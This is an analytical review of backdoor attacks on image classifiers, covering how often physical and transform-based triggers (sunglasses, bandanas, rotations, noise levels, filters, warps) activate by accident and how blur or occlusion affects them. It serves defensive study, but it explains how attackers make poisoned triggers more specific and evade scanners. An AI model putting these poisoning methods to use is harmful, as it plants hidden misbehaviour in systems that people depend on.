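The backdoors in these experiments were meant to work for anyone with the trigger, but those in the 2024 paper by Dao and colleagues should respond only to a particular person wearing a particular accessory, such as Ben in his sunglasses. To measure the false positive rate (Ben in similar sunglasses) and the suspicion rate (other people in Ben's sunglasses), Dao and colleagues took 8,104 additional photographs, more than twice as many as in Wenger and colleagues' original collection.

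Look-alikes for a fake beard activated the backdoor about half the time, while look-alikes for sunglasses did so less than 1% of the time. The sunglasses result resembles Wenger and colleagues' result with eyeglass wearers in the training data. But the sunglasses look-alikes included a headband, which few people would mistake for sunglasses, so the low rate is weaker evidence that the trigger is specific. Even if the researchers also chose the beard look-alikes loosely, a backdoor that activates on about half of the photographs is not specific to one fake beard.

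The sunglasses did worse when other people wore them. To see why, it helps to write down what the attacker wants the model to do. Dao, Doan and Wong (2026), in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, a later version of the same work, state it as a sum of two average penalties:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \,\in\, \text{ordinary photographs}}\big[\ell(F(x), y)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x \,\in\, \text{Ben with the trigger}}\big[\ell(F(x), y_t)\big]$$

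F(x) is the model's output for photograph x, y is the person's real name and y_t is "Ruth". The first average is low when the model recognises people in ordinary photographs. The second is low when it identifies Ben in his sunglasses as Ruth. The formula has no separate term for photographs of Ben's colleagues in the same sunglasses. These count only if they are among the ordinary photographs, which is unlikely if the sunglasses belong to Ben. A model that identified every wearer of the sunglasses as Ruth could therefore make both averages low.

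The 2024 paper added a further penalty for cases in which the backdoor worked for other wearers. This reduced the suspicion rate from 12.5% to 3.9% in one comparison and from 13.9% to 2.5% in another. If ten colleagues wearing the trigger sunglasses walked past the camera every day in similar circumstances, the system would misidentify more than one of them a day at 12.5%, and one about every four days at 2.5%. This is a considerable improvement for the attacker, but over a few months it would still produce enough mistakes for people to notice.

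The penalty left the rate for look-alikes unchanged. This makes sense, because it taught the model to distinguish between wearers, not objects, and so gave it no reason to treat Ben differently when he wore a different fake beard. The bandana experiment by Wenger and colleagues taught the model about other objects but not about who may wear the trigger. An attacker who wants to prevent both kinds of false activation would presumably have to train the model on both other objects and other wearers. Neither team reports doing so, and whether the intended trigger would still work well enough is an open question.

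The untested case of a colleague in her own sunglasses is also hard to predict. Her photograph differs from the intended one in both the person and the object, but the two differences together may not cause fewer false activations than either alone. If the penalty taught the model to label particular people correctly when they wear Ben's sunglasses, the model may not have learned to do the same for a different person in a different pair.

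### Hidden features and biased photographs

Dao and colleagues also found that a trigger works better when it hides features the model needs to recognise the person. Sunglasses cover the eyes and the area around them, so there is less evidence that the wearer is Ben to counteract the trigger. This fits the earlier experiments with triggers on and off the face, since an object on the neck hides nothing the model uses.

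It also makes a specific trigger harder to achieve. Another large pair of sunglasses, a mask or a hat worn low hides the same features, so this part of the trigger's effect does not depend on its colour or design. A useful control would be an object that covers the eyes but looks nothing like sunglasses, such as a strip of plain cardboard. If it activated the backdoor as often as real look-alikes did, resemblance would matter less than the loss of information about the face. After Wenger and colleagues removed the eyeglass wearers, a wide range of accessories activated the sunglasses backdoor, which is at least compatible with this idea.

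Covering the face makes clean models less accurate too, and their mistakes are not always spread evenly across the other identities. The clean model that mistook other people in sunglasses for the target 26% of the time had probably learned to associate dark objects around the eyes with the target, because that was mostly correct in the training data.

The target's eyeglasses had the opposite effect to those of the three volunteers in the study by Wenger and colleagues. Glasses are poor evidence for any one name when several people wear them, but good evidence for the target when the target is the main wearer. An attacker could exploit this by adding correctly labelled photographs of the target in sunglasses, as Dao and colleagues did. But if the attacker chooses a target who is already the main wearer of sunglasses, the model would give visitors in sunglasses the target's name even if nobody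 had tampered with the training data.

Wenger and colleagues used every volunteer as a target, so in three of their ten sunglasses models the target was a person who wore eyeglasses. For 14 of the 15 pairs, these models never misclassified other people in sunglasses as the target, although one might expect them to. Perhaps the two remaining eyeglass wearers provided enough contrast. A small experiment with one, two and three eyeglass wearers in the collection would show how many are necessary.

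### The 2026 version

In 2024, Dao and colleagues presented accidental activation as a limitation of their attack. The 2026 version, published as a conference paper, concentrates on making the attack more reliable. It contains no test with similar objects or other wearers, although it refers readers to a longer version for additional experiments. It uses photographs of 100 people (ten volunteers and 90 public figures) and adds a second task in which the model identifies 46 species of animals. Its reported success rates therefore cannot update the false activation rates from 2024.

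Some of its results do bear on how specific a physical trigger can be. Dao and colleagues poisoned the data with wrong labels in two ways, using either real photographs of a person in sunglasses or ordinary photographs with the same image of the sunglasses pasted on. They then tested both on people wearing the real object. When training adjusted the whole network, the success rate was 99.5% with the real photographs and only 17.3% with the pasted ones. For the fake beard, the rates were 100% and 59.5%.

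The models trained on pasted sunglasses apparently learned a narrow trigger, close to the exact image in the training pictures. The models trained on real photographs learned a wider one, which should be more prone to false activation. The 2026 version could have measured the difference well, since both backdoors came from the same volunteers and the same sunglasses.

Wenger and colleagues, unlike Dao and colleagues, found pasted and real triggers about equally effective, but the two experiments differed in several respects. Wenger and colleagues poisoned up to 40% of the training pictures and adjusted only the last two layers of the network, while Dao and colleagues used 30 poisoned photographs for the sunglasses, or 0.29% of the total. When Dao and colleagues adjusted only the final layer, the pasted sunglasses worked much better, at 72.7%. How exact the trigger has to be therefore seems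 to depend on how much of the network is adjusted during training.

A problem similar to that of other wearers arises with the animal photographs, where the triggers were a tennis ball, a phone and a book, and the attack was meant to make the model mistake a cat for another species. A dog next to a tennis ball is an obvious case in which the backdoor could activate by accident. All 1,406 photographs with a trigger show cats, so the collection cannot be used to measure how often this would happen.

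### Ten volunteers and pretrained networks

Both teams photographed their accessories on about ten volunteers, a small sample given that the results may depend heavily on who is wearing the accessory. The false positive rate in the 2024 paper is an extreme case because it covers only the person whom the attacker wants the system to misidentify. For any one attack, the rate can be based on hundreds of photographs of a single face.

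The choice of volunteers can also determine the result. If one person in ten wears eyeglasses in photographs, the chance that a group of ten includes nobody who does is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$$

A team with such a group would have had no eyeglasses in its ordinary photographs, and might well have reported that every pair of sunglasses activates the backdoor. In a company with 500 employees, the chance of finding no eyeglass wearers is practically zero, so the 100% rate from the seven remaining volunteers is a poor prediction for a large workplace. But if only one employee in 500, on average, wears a headband in the training photographs, there is about a 37% chance that none of 500 people wears one.

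Wenger and colleagues also trained larger models, adding their ten volunteers to a collection of 65 public figures in one experiment and using up to 500 classes in another. The bandana and the sunglasses still worked more than 95% of the time, but the published results for these models cover only the intended triggers. Public figures wear many kinds of glasses and hats, so the larger collections may have contained plenty of contrast examples. Testing the 26 accessories again would have shown whether the bandana backdoor had become more specific.

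False activation could be more common among strangers than among employees, because the classifier can only choose from a fixed list of names. The people in the accessory photographs were volunteers whose faces the models had learned, so a volunteer in a headband had a correct answer on the list. A visitor has no correct answer, so the classifier must give some employee's name, and it has no training photographs of the visitor that would make Ruth a less likely choice. These experiments did not measure false activation among strangers. A system that rejects uncertain answers might turn some of the errors into refusals, but neither study tested this.

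Finally, both teams used fine-tuning, which means they took a network that others had trained on a large collection of pictures and continued training it on their own pictures. Such a network can represent many features of faces before the attacker does anything. Wenger and colleagues think these features may already include real objects such as sunglasses, unlike artificial patterns. If the network represents all eyewear in a similar way, and fine-tuning adjusts only its last two layers, the backdoor has little chance to learn the difference between two pairs of glasses. A network trained from scratch, or fine-tuned in all its layers, might distinguish them better.

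The type of network could matter just as much. In the animal experiments, Dao and colleagues prepared poisoned pictures with one network and used them to train another. The attack succeeded 81.5% of the time when both were ResNet18, but at most 0.4% when the second was any of three other types. These rates are for the intended trigger, not look-alikes, but they show how much a backdoor can depend on the network that learns it. Wenger and colleagues do not say which of their three network types they used for the 26 accessories.

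## Occlusion, blur, compression and noise

Poor pictures, such as photographs that are blurred, heavily compressed or partly covered by a hand, can also make a model give wrong names. Researchers can measure missed activation by blurring photographs of people in the bandana, and false activation by blurring photographs of bareheaded people. Several teams have run both experiments, but for the pictures without a trigger they usually published only the model's accuracy, not the wrong names it gave.

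### What a fall in accuracy leaves open

Wenger and colleagues altered their test photographs in three ways but left the training photographs unchanged. They applied Gaussian blur, which mixes each pixel with its neighbours over an area set by the kernel size, which they varied from 1 to 40. They compressed the photographs as JPEG files at levels from 1 to 39, and they added Gaussian noise, a random change to every pixel, with a standard deviation from 1 to 60. For the bandana and the sunglasses, the attack success rate stayed high even when accuracy on ordinary photographs fell noticeably. For some of the smaller triggers, attack success and accuracy fell together.

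These rates are weak evidence about false activation, because a blurred face can receive any of nine wrong names. Suppose a model misnames 40% of the blurred photographs of Ruth's nine colleagues, for an accuracy of 60%. The share of these photographs that receive Ruth's name could be about 4.4%, if the errors spread evenly over the wrong names, or 40%, if every error is a false activation.

A table with one row for each real person and one column for each answer would separate the two cases. Wenger and colleagues published such a table for the earring models, using unaltered photographs. The same table for blurred photographs would show whether more faces are labelled Ruth as the blur increases, though it would again need a clean model for comparison. The ten targets offer another check. If all ten models mislabel blurred faces as the same volunteer, that person is easy to confuse with others.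 If the most common wrong label changes with the target, the backdoor is the likely cause.

Even without such a chart, the two published rates set a rough limit. The error rate on corrupted pictures without a trigger is an upper limit, as before. False activations are also unlikely to exceed the attack success rate under the same corruption, because adding the trigger should make the target's name more likely. If A is the accuracy and S the attack success rate, both under the same corruption, then

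$$\text{FAR} \lesssim \min(1 - A,\; S)$$

For some of the smaller triggers, S fell along with accuracy, so blur alone is unlikely to have made the model classify most faces as the target class. S stayed high for the bandana and the sunglasses, so for these triggers only the accuracy limits how often blur alone could have had this effect.

An experiment with printed pictures shows how widely the possibilities range. In *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) photographed printed pictures of dogs and food, with and without triggers. Their own triggers were objects added by an image generator, such as a red flower. They compared these with older triggers, including the BadNets patch and WaNet, which slightly warps the whole picture. They did not report which classes the misclassified prints were assigned to.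 The last column applies the limit above.

| Trigger | Prints | Accuracy without trigger | Attack success | Approximate limit on false activation |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patch | Dogs | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch | Food | 40% | 7% | 7% |
| Warping | Dogs | 33% | 76% | 67% |
| Red flower | Dogs | 93% | 98% | 7% |
| Nuts | Food | 67% | 93% | 33% |

The patch model misclassified 60% of the food prints, but probably no more than about 7% of the prints were false activations. Accuracy can therefore fall sharply with hardly any false activation. The warping trigger is more worrying. It appears to survive printing, with a success rate of 76%, but the model also misclassified two-thirds of the prints without a trigger. If most of those errors went to the target class, printing alone was activating the backdoor. The samples were probably small, since the percentages fit a test on 42 dog pictures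 and 30 food pictures.

### Moving, covering and recolouring the trigger

Other experiments measured missed activation by changing the trigger itself. In *Trembling triggers*, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) tested a face recognition model that covered 2,622 people and had been backdoored by another team. The trigger was a partly transparent square pattern in a fixed place. Pasquini and Böhme altered only the square, before adding it to each photograph. With the original square, the attack succeeded on 89% of the photographs.

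They rotated, resized, sheared and shifted the square, removed parts of it and changed its colours, and plotted attack success against the strength of each change. For most changes, success fell steadily as the strength increased. Shrinking the square reduced success much more than enlarging it, while changing its sharpness had almost no effect. A few changes increased success, including more contrast, less transparency and a shift towards the centre of the picture. When the square moved, success peaked at multiples of eight pixels, possibly because JPEG compression processes a picture in blocks of eight by eight pixels.

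Pasquini and Böhme looked for the mildest version of each change that brought attack success below 50%. No change was enough unless a person could see it. Saving the finished pictures as JPEG files at a common quality setting lowered attack success by less than one percentage point on average for each of the 18 changes they made to the square.

Eight volunteers also held a printed copy of the square next to their faces in front of a webcam. The printed square activated the backdoor about as often as a digital square in the same position, although the model's confidence was generally lower. The model had not been trained on the volunteers' faces, and the researchers first photographed each volunteer without the square. The model's outputs for those photographs would have been a small test of false activation on unfamiliar faces, but the published results cover only the pictures with a trigger.

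Li and colleagues studied a far more fragile trigger, a black and grey square three pixels wide on the small images of CIFAR-10. Moving it by two or three pixels cut attack success from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the grey also reduced success sharply, while lightening it had little effect.

They then altered the whole picture, both with and without the trigger. Mirroring it reduced attack success to about 1%. Shrinking it by four pixels and filling the margin with black reduced success to below 2%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures was still 88% or 91%, depending on the network. By the limit above, the backdoor probably activated on fewer than 2% of the shrunken ordinary pictures. The trigger seems to have been quite specific, since these simple changes were enough to stop it from working in most cases.

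Li and colleagues next trained models on randomly mirrored and shrunk poisoned pictures. The attack's success rate returned to 100% under both changes. The new backdoor also worked on a few printed pictures photographed from near and far, where the original had failed.

The effect on false activation is unknown. With S back at 100%, attack success no longer sets a limit on it, and the results for the new models cover only pictures with the trigger. There is reason to suspect a problem, because the researchers describe shrinking only the poisoned pictures. Unless the ordinary pictures had black margins for some other reason, a margin always came with the target label, and the model could have learned to treat the margin as a trigger. Running shrunken ordinary pictures through the new models would show whether it did.

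### Ordinary photographs that receive the target's name

Pasquini and Böhme did report which classes the errors fell into for one kind of picture without a trigger, ordinary uncorrupted photographs. They ran these through the backdoored model and the clean model it came from, and grouped them by whether the square would have overlapped the face. When there would have been no overlap, the face was typically small.

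| Position of the square, if present | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, backdoored model | Named as target, clean model | Named as target, backdoored model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Off the face | 54% | 48% | 0% | 32% |
| Over the edge of the face | 98% | 95% | 0% | 3% |
| Over the edge and the mouth | 97% | 91% | 0% | 6% |

For the small faces, the backdoor lowered accuracy by only six points but raised the share classified as the target from 0% to 32%. The clean model's errors had been misclassifications as people other than the target. In every row, roughly 60% of the backdoored model's errors were misclassifications as the target, compared with the 0.04% or so expected if errors were spread evenly over the 2,621 wrong names.

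A classifier calculates a score for every name and answers with the highest. To identify Ben as Ruth, it must at least satisfy

$$Z_{\text{Ruth}}(x) > Z_{\text{Ben}}(x)$$

where Z is the score for a name and x is the photograph. The bandana makes this happen by raising Ruth's score. A face that is small, blurred or partly covered could make it happen by lowering Ben's, provided that training on the poisoned pictures has left Ruth's score above the others when the evidence is poor. Pasquini and Böhme describe something similar, a bias towards the target on the photographs that the clean model already found difficult.

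The same tendency appeared in a backdoored model that estimates age, where the target class was "0 to 2 years". Attack success was below 85% with the full trigger, but never fell below 40%, even with the trigger completely removed. The original model was only about 55% accurate, and almost all of the backdoored model's errors were predictions of the target class. The 40% may include some images of real infants, and the researchers don't give the equivalent rate for the clean model, so the backdoor could account for less than 40%.

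None of these photographs had added blur or noise, but the results suggest how such changes might activate the backdoor. If blur raised the error rate of a model like this to 20%, and 60% of the errors were still predictions of the target class, 12% of the blurred photographs would activate the backdoor. This may not hold for every model. The patch model that Wang and colleagues tested on printed food made many more errors, but few, if any, were predictions of the target class.

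### Noise, and the missing measurement

A search that prioritized papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that reports how often a backdoored model assigns trigger-free images to the target class when they are blurred, compressed, noisy or partly covered. Such a figure may exist, but researchers do not routinely publish it, even though many of them already have the necessary data.

In *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) applied 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths to pictures with and without triggers. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell similarly under most corruptions, whereas attack success stayed high under some and dropped sharply under others. They needed the model's answer for every corrupted picture to calculate these rates, so they could have counted how many corrupted pictures without triggers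 were classified as the target with little extra work. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off* also omits this count.

*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) reports 77.6% accuracy and 100% attack success under JPEG compression in one setting, so the false activation rate could be anything up to about 22%.

*Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware* (Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney, 2020) came closest to the missing measurement. The researchers added increasing noise to pictures without a trigger. In a demonstration with four classes, the noise had little effect on the clean model but shifted the backdoored model's answers towards the target class, which they call a "sink". They plot the scores but do not give the share of pictures that reached the target.

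Their larger tests counted how often a model was more than 95% confident in any answer. For one type of network, the clean model was this confident on 19% of inputs and a backdoored one on 99.9%. The count includes confident answers for every class, so it is not a false activation rate. The noise was also far stronger than a working camera would produce, with a standard deviation ten times the amount that the trigger added to a pixel. The inputs were pure noise because adding a photograph made almost no difference.

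Weak noise should behave differently. Erichson and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, it changes the score for class k by an average of

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta Z_k] \approx \sigma \sum_i g_i \, \mathbb{E}[\eta_i] = 0$$

Here σ is the strength of the noise, η_i is the random change to pixel i, and g_i is how sensitive the score is to that pixel. The random changes average to zero, so no class's score rises on average. An individual picture can still change class if two of its scores were already close. The shift towards the target class appears only when the noise is too strong for this approximation.

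Changes to the network can have a similar effect. *PSBD* used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.

*PSBD* (2024) describes a backdoored model in which almost all the ordinary training pictures that changed class under dropout moved to the target class. But in a clean model, about 60% of the pictures that changed class also moved to a single class, so a favoured class does not by itself prove that a backdoor exists. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work which found that small changes designed to fool a backdoored model lead disproportionately to the target class. Blur and camera noise are not designed to fool the model, so they may lead to the target class much less often.

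Corruption can also create the trigger by accident. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) examines triggers that are statistical rules, which some unaltered pictures satisfy. One rule, based on the frequencies in a picture, was meant to cover 3% of pictures. Artificial fog raised the share to 32%, while artificial snow lowered it to 0.2%. These figures show how many pictures satisfy the rule, not how a model classifies them.

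| Study | Altered pictures with the trigger | Altered pictures without it | Published result for pictures without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenger and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Accuracy |
| Pasquini and Böhme | Yes, the trigger only | No | Share named as target, unaltered pictures |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Accuracy, original attack only |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Accuracy |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Accuracy |
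| Erichson and colleagues | No | Yes | Share of confident answers, any class |

### Hidden features or a recognised object

Occlusion is harder to interpret than blur, because whatever covers a face, such as a mask, a hand or sunglasses, is also an object in the picture. If a door system identifies Ben as Ruth when he has a hand over his eyes, the hand may have resembled the trigger, or it may have hidden the features that identify Ben. Dao and colleagues found that triggers work better when they hide such features, which makes the second explanation plausible. It cannot explain every false activation, since headbands activated the bandana backdoor while leaving the middle of the face visible.

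The occlusion tests by Pasquini and Böhme cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Removing part of the square exposed the photograph underneath, whereas a real hand over a sticker hides both the sticker and the skin around it. They also found that the attack worked better when the square did not touch the face. This seems to contradict Dao and colleagues, but the faces in those images were small, and the model classified 32% of them as the target without any square. In both studies, the model may have predicted the target more readily because the images contained less evidence of who the person was.

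A direct test would vary the object and the hidden features separately. With sunglasses as the trigger, it would need four kinds of photograph of the same people. The table shows the answer each explanation predicts for Ben.

| Photograph of Ben | Model reacts to the object | Model reacts to missing features | Model needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger sunglasses, eyes hidden | Ruth | Ruth | Ruth |
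| Hand or plain card, eyes hidden | Ben | Ruth | Ben |
| Trigger sunglasses, eyes visible | Ruth | Ben | Ben |
| Bare face | Ben | Ben | Ben |

The third kind is the hardest to produce. Ben could push the sunglasses up onto his forehead, but that moves the trigger, and the backdoor might fail to activate only because of the new position. An image editor could instead paint his eyes over the lenses, which keeps the frame in place but changes how the sunglasses look. Using both versions would help, because if either one activates the backdoor, the eyes do not have to be hidden for it to activate.

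The covers should also vary, because a dark card might resemble sunglasses. Testers could use a hand, a pale card and a digitally blurred strip, all hiding the same area. Similar activation rates for all three would suggest that hiding the eyes causes the activation, while a high rate for only one would suggest that the cover's appearance does. Covering an equal area around the mouth would then show whether the model responds specifically to the loss of the eyes or to any loss of information about the face. Testers also have to run the same photographs through a clean model.

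Whether the model reacts to the sunglasses themselves or to the missing facial features would affect which contrast examples an attacker needs. If it reacts to the sunglasses, correctly labelled photographs of people in other sunglasses should make the trigger more specific. If it reacts to the missing features, those photographs may still help, because they also hide the eyes, but photographs of people in clear eyeglasses should help much less. Eyeglasses did help in the experiment by Wenger and colleagues, so that model, at least, had probably learned something about the object.

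## Triggers that are themselves ordinary image changes

A hand over the eyes can only imitate a pair of sunglasses. But an attacker can also choose a trigger that is itself an everyday change to a picture, such as a photo filter, a tilt or a smile. An innocent photograph may then contain the trigger itself. How often the backdoor switches on by mistake depends on how common each version of the change is and how often the model responds to it:

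$$\text{FAR} = \sum_s P(s)\, r(s)$$

Here s is one version of the change, such as a tilt of 20°, P(s) is the share of ordinary pictures that have it, and r(s) is the share of those pictures that the classifier labels as the target. Suppose a backdoor is meant to make the door system identify anyone who smiles as Ruth. If 30% of visitors smile at the camera and the backdoor responds to 90% of those smiles, the false activation rate is 27%, or 540 of the 2,000 daily visitors.

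A smile would also be hard to establish as a trigger, because many employees smile in ordinary training photographs labelled with their own names. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* makes this point about any feature that is more common than the attacker's false labels, since the correctly labelled pictures weaken the link between the feature and the false label. An attacker therefore needs a change that is rare in the training pictures, or one exact version of a common change.

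### Tilted signs and bottles

Rotation may be a rare change, since most road signs stand upright. In *Just Rotate it*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) rotated pictures of German traffic signs and labelled them as the 20 km/h speed limit. They then tested the trained models on signs rotated in 5° steps around the full circle. They called an angle vulnerable if the model misread at least half of the signs as the 20 km/h limit.

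A model trained with a 30° trigger was vulnerable to rotations from 25° to 45°, and one trained with a 90° trigger was vulnerable from 75° to 110°. A model trained with a 15° trigger responded most strongly at 20°. The models had evidently learned a range of angles on one side of upright. This helps the attacker, because nobody can set up a sign at an exact angle in front of a moving camera.

People's heads tilt more than road signs do. Suppose a face recognition model had the same range of 25° to 45°, and visitors' head tilts were normally distributed around upright with a standard deviation of 10°. About 0.6% of visitors would tilt their heads far enough in the right direction, and the system would misidentify 6 to 12 of 2,000 visitors a day. With the 90° trigger, it would misidentify almost nobody.

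Small angles are riskier for the attacker. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) had warned that simple geometric changes make poor triggers, because the altered picture can be identical to an ordinary picture of the same scene from another viewpoint. The results for 15° support this warning. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues trained an object detector, which finds and labels the objects in a scene, to overlook tilted bottles. A missed upright bottle is a possible false activation, and the clean detector's misses are the baseline. The table shows the results when 5% of the training pictures were poisoned.

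| Trigger angle | Upright bottles missed, clean detector | Upright bottles missed, backdoored detector | Tilted bottles missed, clean detector | Tilted bottles missed, backdoored detector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15° | 14.3% | 41.1% | 36.4% | 95.3% |
| 30° | 14.3% | 15.6% | 49.1% | 98.6% |
| 45° | 14.3% | 16.9% | 59.3% | 98.2% |
| 90° | 14.3% | 15.5% | 79.7% | 96.7% |

The detector with the 15° backdoor missed 27 percentage points more upright bottles than the clean detector. For the larger angles, the excess was below 3 points, which could be chance, since the test used only 30 different bottles. The problem did not show in the detector's usual quality score, averaged over 20 kinds of object, which was 89.5% with the 15° backdoor and 89.0% without any backdoor.

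The last two columns also show why rare angles are attractive as triggers. The clean detector already missed 80% of the bottles lying on their sides, so the 90° backdoor raised the miss rate by only 17 points. Some of the attack's apparent success at that angle is therefore ordinary failure on unfamiliar pictures.

Many developers train on randomly rotated copies of their images to make a model more reliable. If those copies have correct labels, they act as contrast examples. Training with random rotations of up to 45° in either direction cut the success rate of the 30° trigger on traffic signs from 80% to 0.6%. However, the model became vulnerable to rotations between 65° and 80°, where the attack succeeded up to about 60% of the time.

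This probably happened because the training program also rotated the poisoned pictures. They had started at 30°, so they now covered angles from −15° to 75°, while the ordinary pictures covered −45° to 45°. Beyond 45°, the model saw only signs with the wrong label. The 90° trigger fits this explanation too, since its poisoned pictures now covered 45° to 135° and its vulnerable range grew from 75°–110° to 60°–135°. An owner who tested the model only at the angles used in training would conclude that the backdoor was gone.

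Rotating the training images through the full 360 degrees reduced attack success to almost zero at every trigger angle. Wu and colleagues note that this usually lowers accuracy on clean images, especially for traffic signs.

### Noise of a chosen strength

Every digital photograph contains some noise, so a noise trigger can work only if the model distinguishes between noise strengths. In *NoiseAttack*, Miah, Icer and colleagues (2024) trained models to do this with pictures of aeroplanes. The models were meant to label an aeroplane "bird" when weak random noise was added, and "cat" when the added noise had twice the standard deviation. Noisy pictures of everything else kept their correct labels during training.

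Those correctly labelled pictures are contrast examples that limit the backdoor to one source class, much as Dao and colleagues' penalty limited it to one wearer. They seem to have worked, since one CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 90.1% on the other nine classes, compared with a clean accuracy of 93.1%. If the 90.1% refers to noisy pictures, as the researchers' interpretation implies, at most about 10% of those pictures can have falsely activated the backdoor.

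The researchers counted how often a noisy picture received the answer intended for the other noise level, to measure how finely the models separated the two. The table covers aeroplanes and trucks, which were tested in separate models, with 10% of the pictures poisoned.

| Standard deviations of the two noise triggers | Aeroplanes, intended answer | Aeroplanes, other level's answer | Trucks, intended answer | Trucks, other level's answer |
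|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 and 7.5 | 81% | 12% | 87% | 12% |
| 5 and 10 | 91% | 3% | 92% | 2% |
| 5 and 12.5 | 89% | 1% | 90% | 2% |

A model could thus distinguish doubled noise from the original level fairly well, but it confused a 50% increase with the original about one time in eight. Errors did not always become rarer as the gap between levels grew. With 5% of the pictures poisoned, the aeroplane model gave the other level's answer 21% of the time at noise levels 5 and 12.5, the pair furthest apart.

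The most effective noise level also differed from the trained level. A trigger trained at a standard deviation of 10 worked best at 13 in two of the CIFAR-10 models, and one trained at 5 worked best at 7 when it was the only trigger. In a model with three noise triggers, the weakest was trained at 5 but had its highest success rate at 3, so the backdoor began responding well below the level the attacker chose.

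Aeroplanes photographed in poor light could falsely activate the backdoor. Every training image of an aeroplane with added noise had a wrong label, so the classifier never learned from a correctly labelled noisy aeroplane. Correctly labelled noisy birds and trucks do not fill this gap. The experiments used computer-generated noise, whereas a camera's noise varies with brightness and is altered by the camera's processing. Photographing the same model aeroplane in gradually dimmer light would show whether this difference prevents false activation in ordinary pictures.

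### Filters, reflections and sunset light

Many people apply the same few photo filters. If the trigger were a popular filter, everyone who innocently used it would activate the backdoor. A rare filter would avoid this only if the model could distinguish it from the popular ones.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, trained several models with a simple photo filter as the trigger. The attack succeeded on 93% to 99% of images, depending on the model and dataset. These rates are for the intended filter only.

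Filters also cause many errors without any backdoor. Cheng and colleagues ran altered pictures through their nine models before poisoning them:

| Change to the picture | Lowest accuracy of a clean model | Highest accuracy of a clean model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Instagram-style filter | 16% | 68% |
| Added reflection | 41% | 67% |
| Sunset style | 55% | 88% |

Reflections are equally ordinary. The attack that uses them adds a faint second image, as if the camera had taken the picture through glass. At an office entrance with a glass door, innocent photographs could contain similar reflections every day. The attacker would need the model to respond to one reflected image and ignore the rest. A tester would have to separate any false activations from the 33% to 59% of pictures that clean models already got wrong.

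Sets of ready-made models could make this work easier. TrojAI, a US research programme on backdoor detection, has published a set of 500 backdoored and 500 clean models. If such a set included filter triggers, a tester could apply unrelated filters to images and measure the false activation rate on the backdoored models and the baseline on the clean ones.

Cheng and colleagues used a sunset style as a trigger. They trained an image generator on photographs of sunsets so that it could make any picture look as if it had been taken at sunset. They expected that a model would have to learn a complex combination of features to recognise the style. Instead, it learned to rely on the pictures' purplish colour, so a plain purple filter was enough to activate the backdoor.

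To remedy this, the researchers looked for such shortcuts and trained the model not to rely on them. They identified the parts of the network that responded much more strongly to the sunset pictures than to the originals. A second generator then produced pictures with whatever simple feature activated those parts, and the researchers added these pictures to the training set with their correct labels. They retrained the model and repeated the process until they could find no more simple features. In the example they show, the first two rounds produced mainly colour filters, and the third produced something subtler.

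These pictures serve the same purpose as the five extra bandanas in the experiment by Wenger and colleagues, but the search uses the model's responses to find which look-alikes matter, so nobody has to guess in advance. However, the search can only find features that the second generator can produce, and the researchers made this generator slightly simpler than the one that creates the trigger.

The evidence that retraining narrowed the trigger comes from a scanner, a program that searches a model for simple image changes that make it assign many pictures to one class. The scanner flagged five of the nine backdoored models before retraining and none afterwards, which suggests that simple substitutes for the trigger had become rarer or harder to find. It didn't measure how many purple-tinted photographs activated the backdoor before or after retraining.

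In a separate test of milder changes, Cheng and colleagues raised and lowered the brightness, saturation and contrast of ordinary pictures by 20% and showed them to two backdoored traffic-sign models. The models' accuracy stayed between 90% and 92%, compared with 92% on unaltered pictures. At most about 10% of the altered pictures can have caused false activations, and the true share is probably much lower, because the models already misclassified about 8% of the unaltered pictures. This result can't be extended to a strong purple tint, which is a much larger change.

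Photographs taken at sunset are harder to rule out as a cause of false activations. Cheng and colleagues define an attack as stealthy if a picture with the trigger looks like a natural picture of its real class. But as the generator gets better at imitating a sunset, real sunset photographs resemble the trigger more closely. Adding correctly labeled sunset photographs to the training data might prevent these false activations, but it could also weaken the intended trigger.

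The generator may leave traces that a real sunset lacks, and the model may have learned to rely on those. If so, real sunsets would not activate the backdoor, and the trigger would be more specific than described. Running photographs of the same road signs at midday and at sunset through a backdoored and a clean model would show whether real sunsets activate the backdoor.

### One warp among many

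WaNet uses a nearly invisible trigger that slightly stretches and compresses different parts of the picture. The attacker chooses one pattern of stretching, called a warp, and applies it to every poisoned picture.

The first models that Nguyen and Tran trained had high clean accuracy and high attack success, but they responded to tiny traces that the warping had left in individual pixels, not to the shape of the warp. The researchers therefore added correctly labelled images with other warps to the training data. A model that reacted to any sign of warping would misclassify these images, so training penalised that response.

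After this training, the models classified pictures with other warps almost as accurately as unaltered ones.

| Collection | Accuracy, unaltered pictures | Accuracy, other warps | Success of the trigger warp | Upper limit on false activation, other warps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits | 99.5% | 98.2% | 99.9% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2% | 93.6% | 99.6% | 6.5% |
| Traffic signs | 99.0% | 98.0% | 98.8% | 2.0% |
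| Face attributes | 79.0% | 76.7% | 99.3% | 23.3% |

The last column gives an upper limit because it counts every error as a false activation. For the face attributes, such as smiling or wearing heavy make-up, this limit is high mainly because the task is difficult even without a warp. The small drops from the first accuracy column to the second are a better indication that other warps rarely switched on the backdoor.

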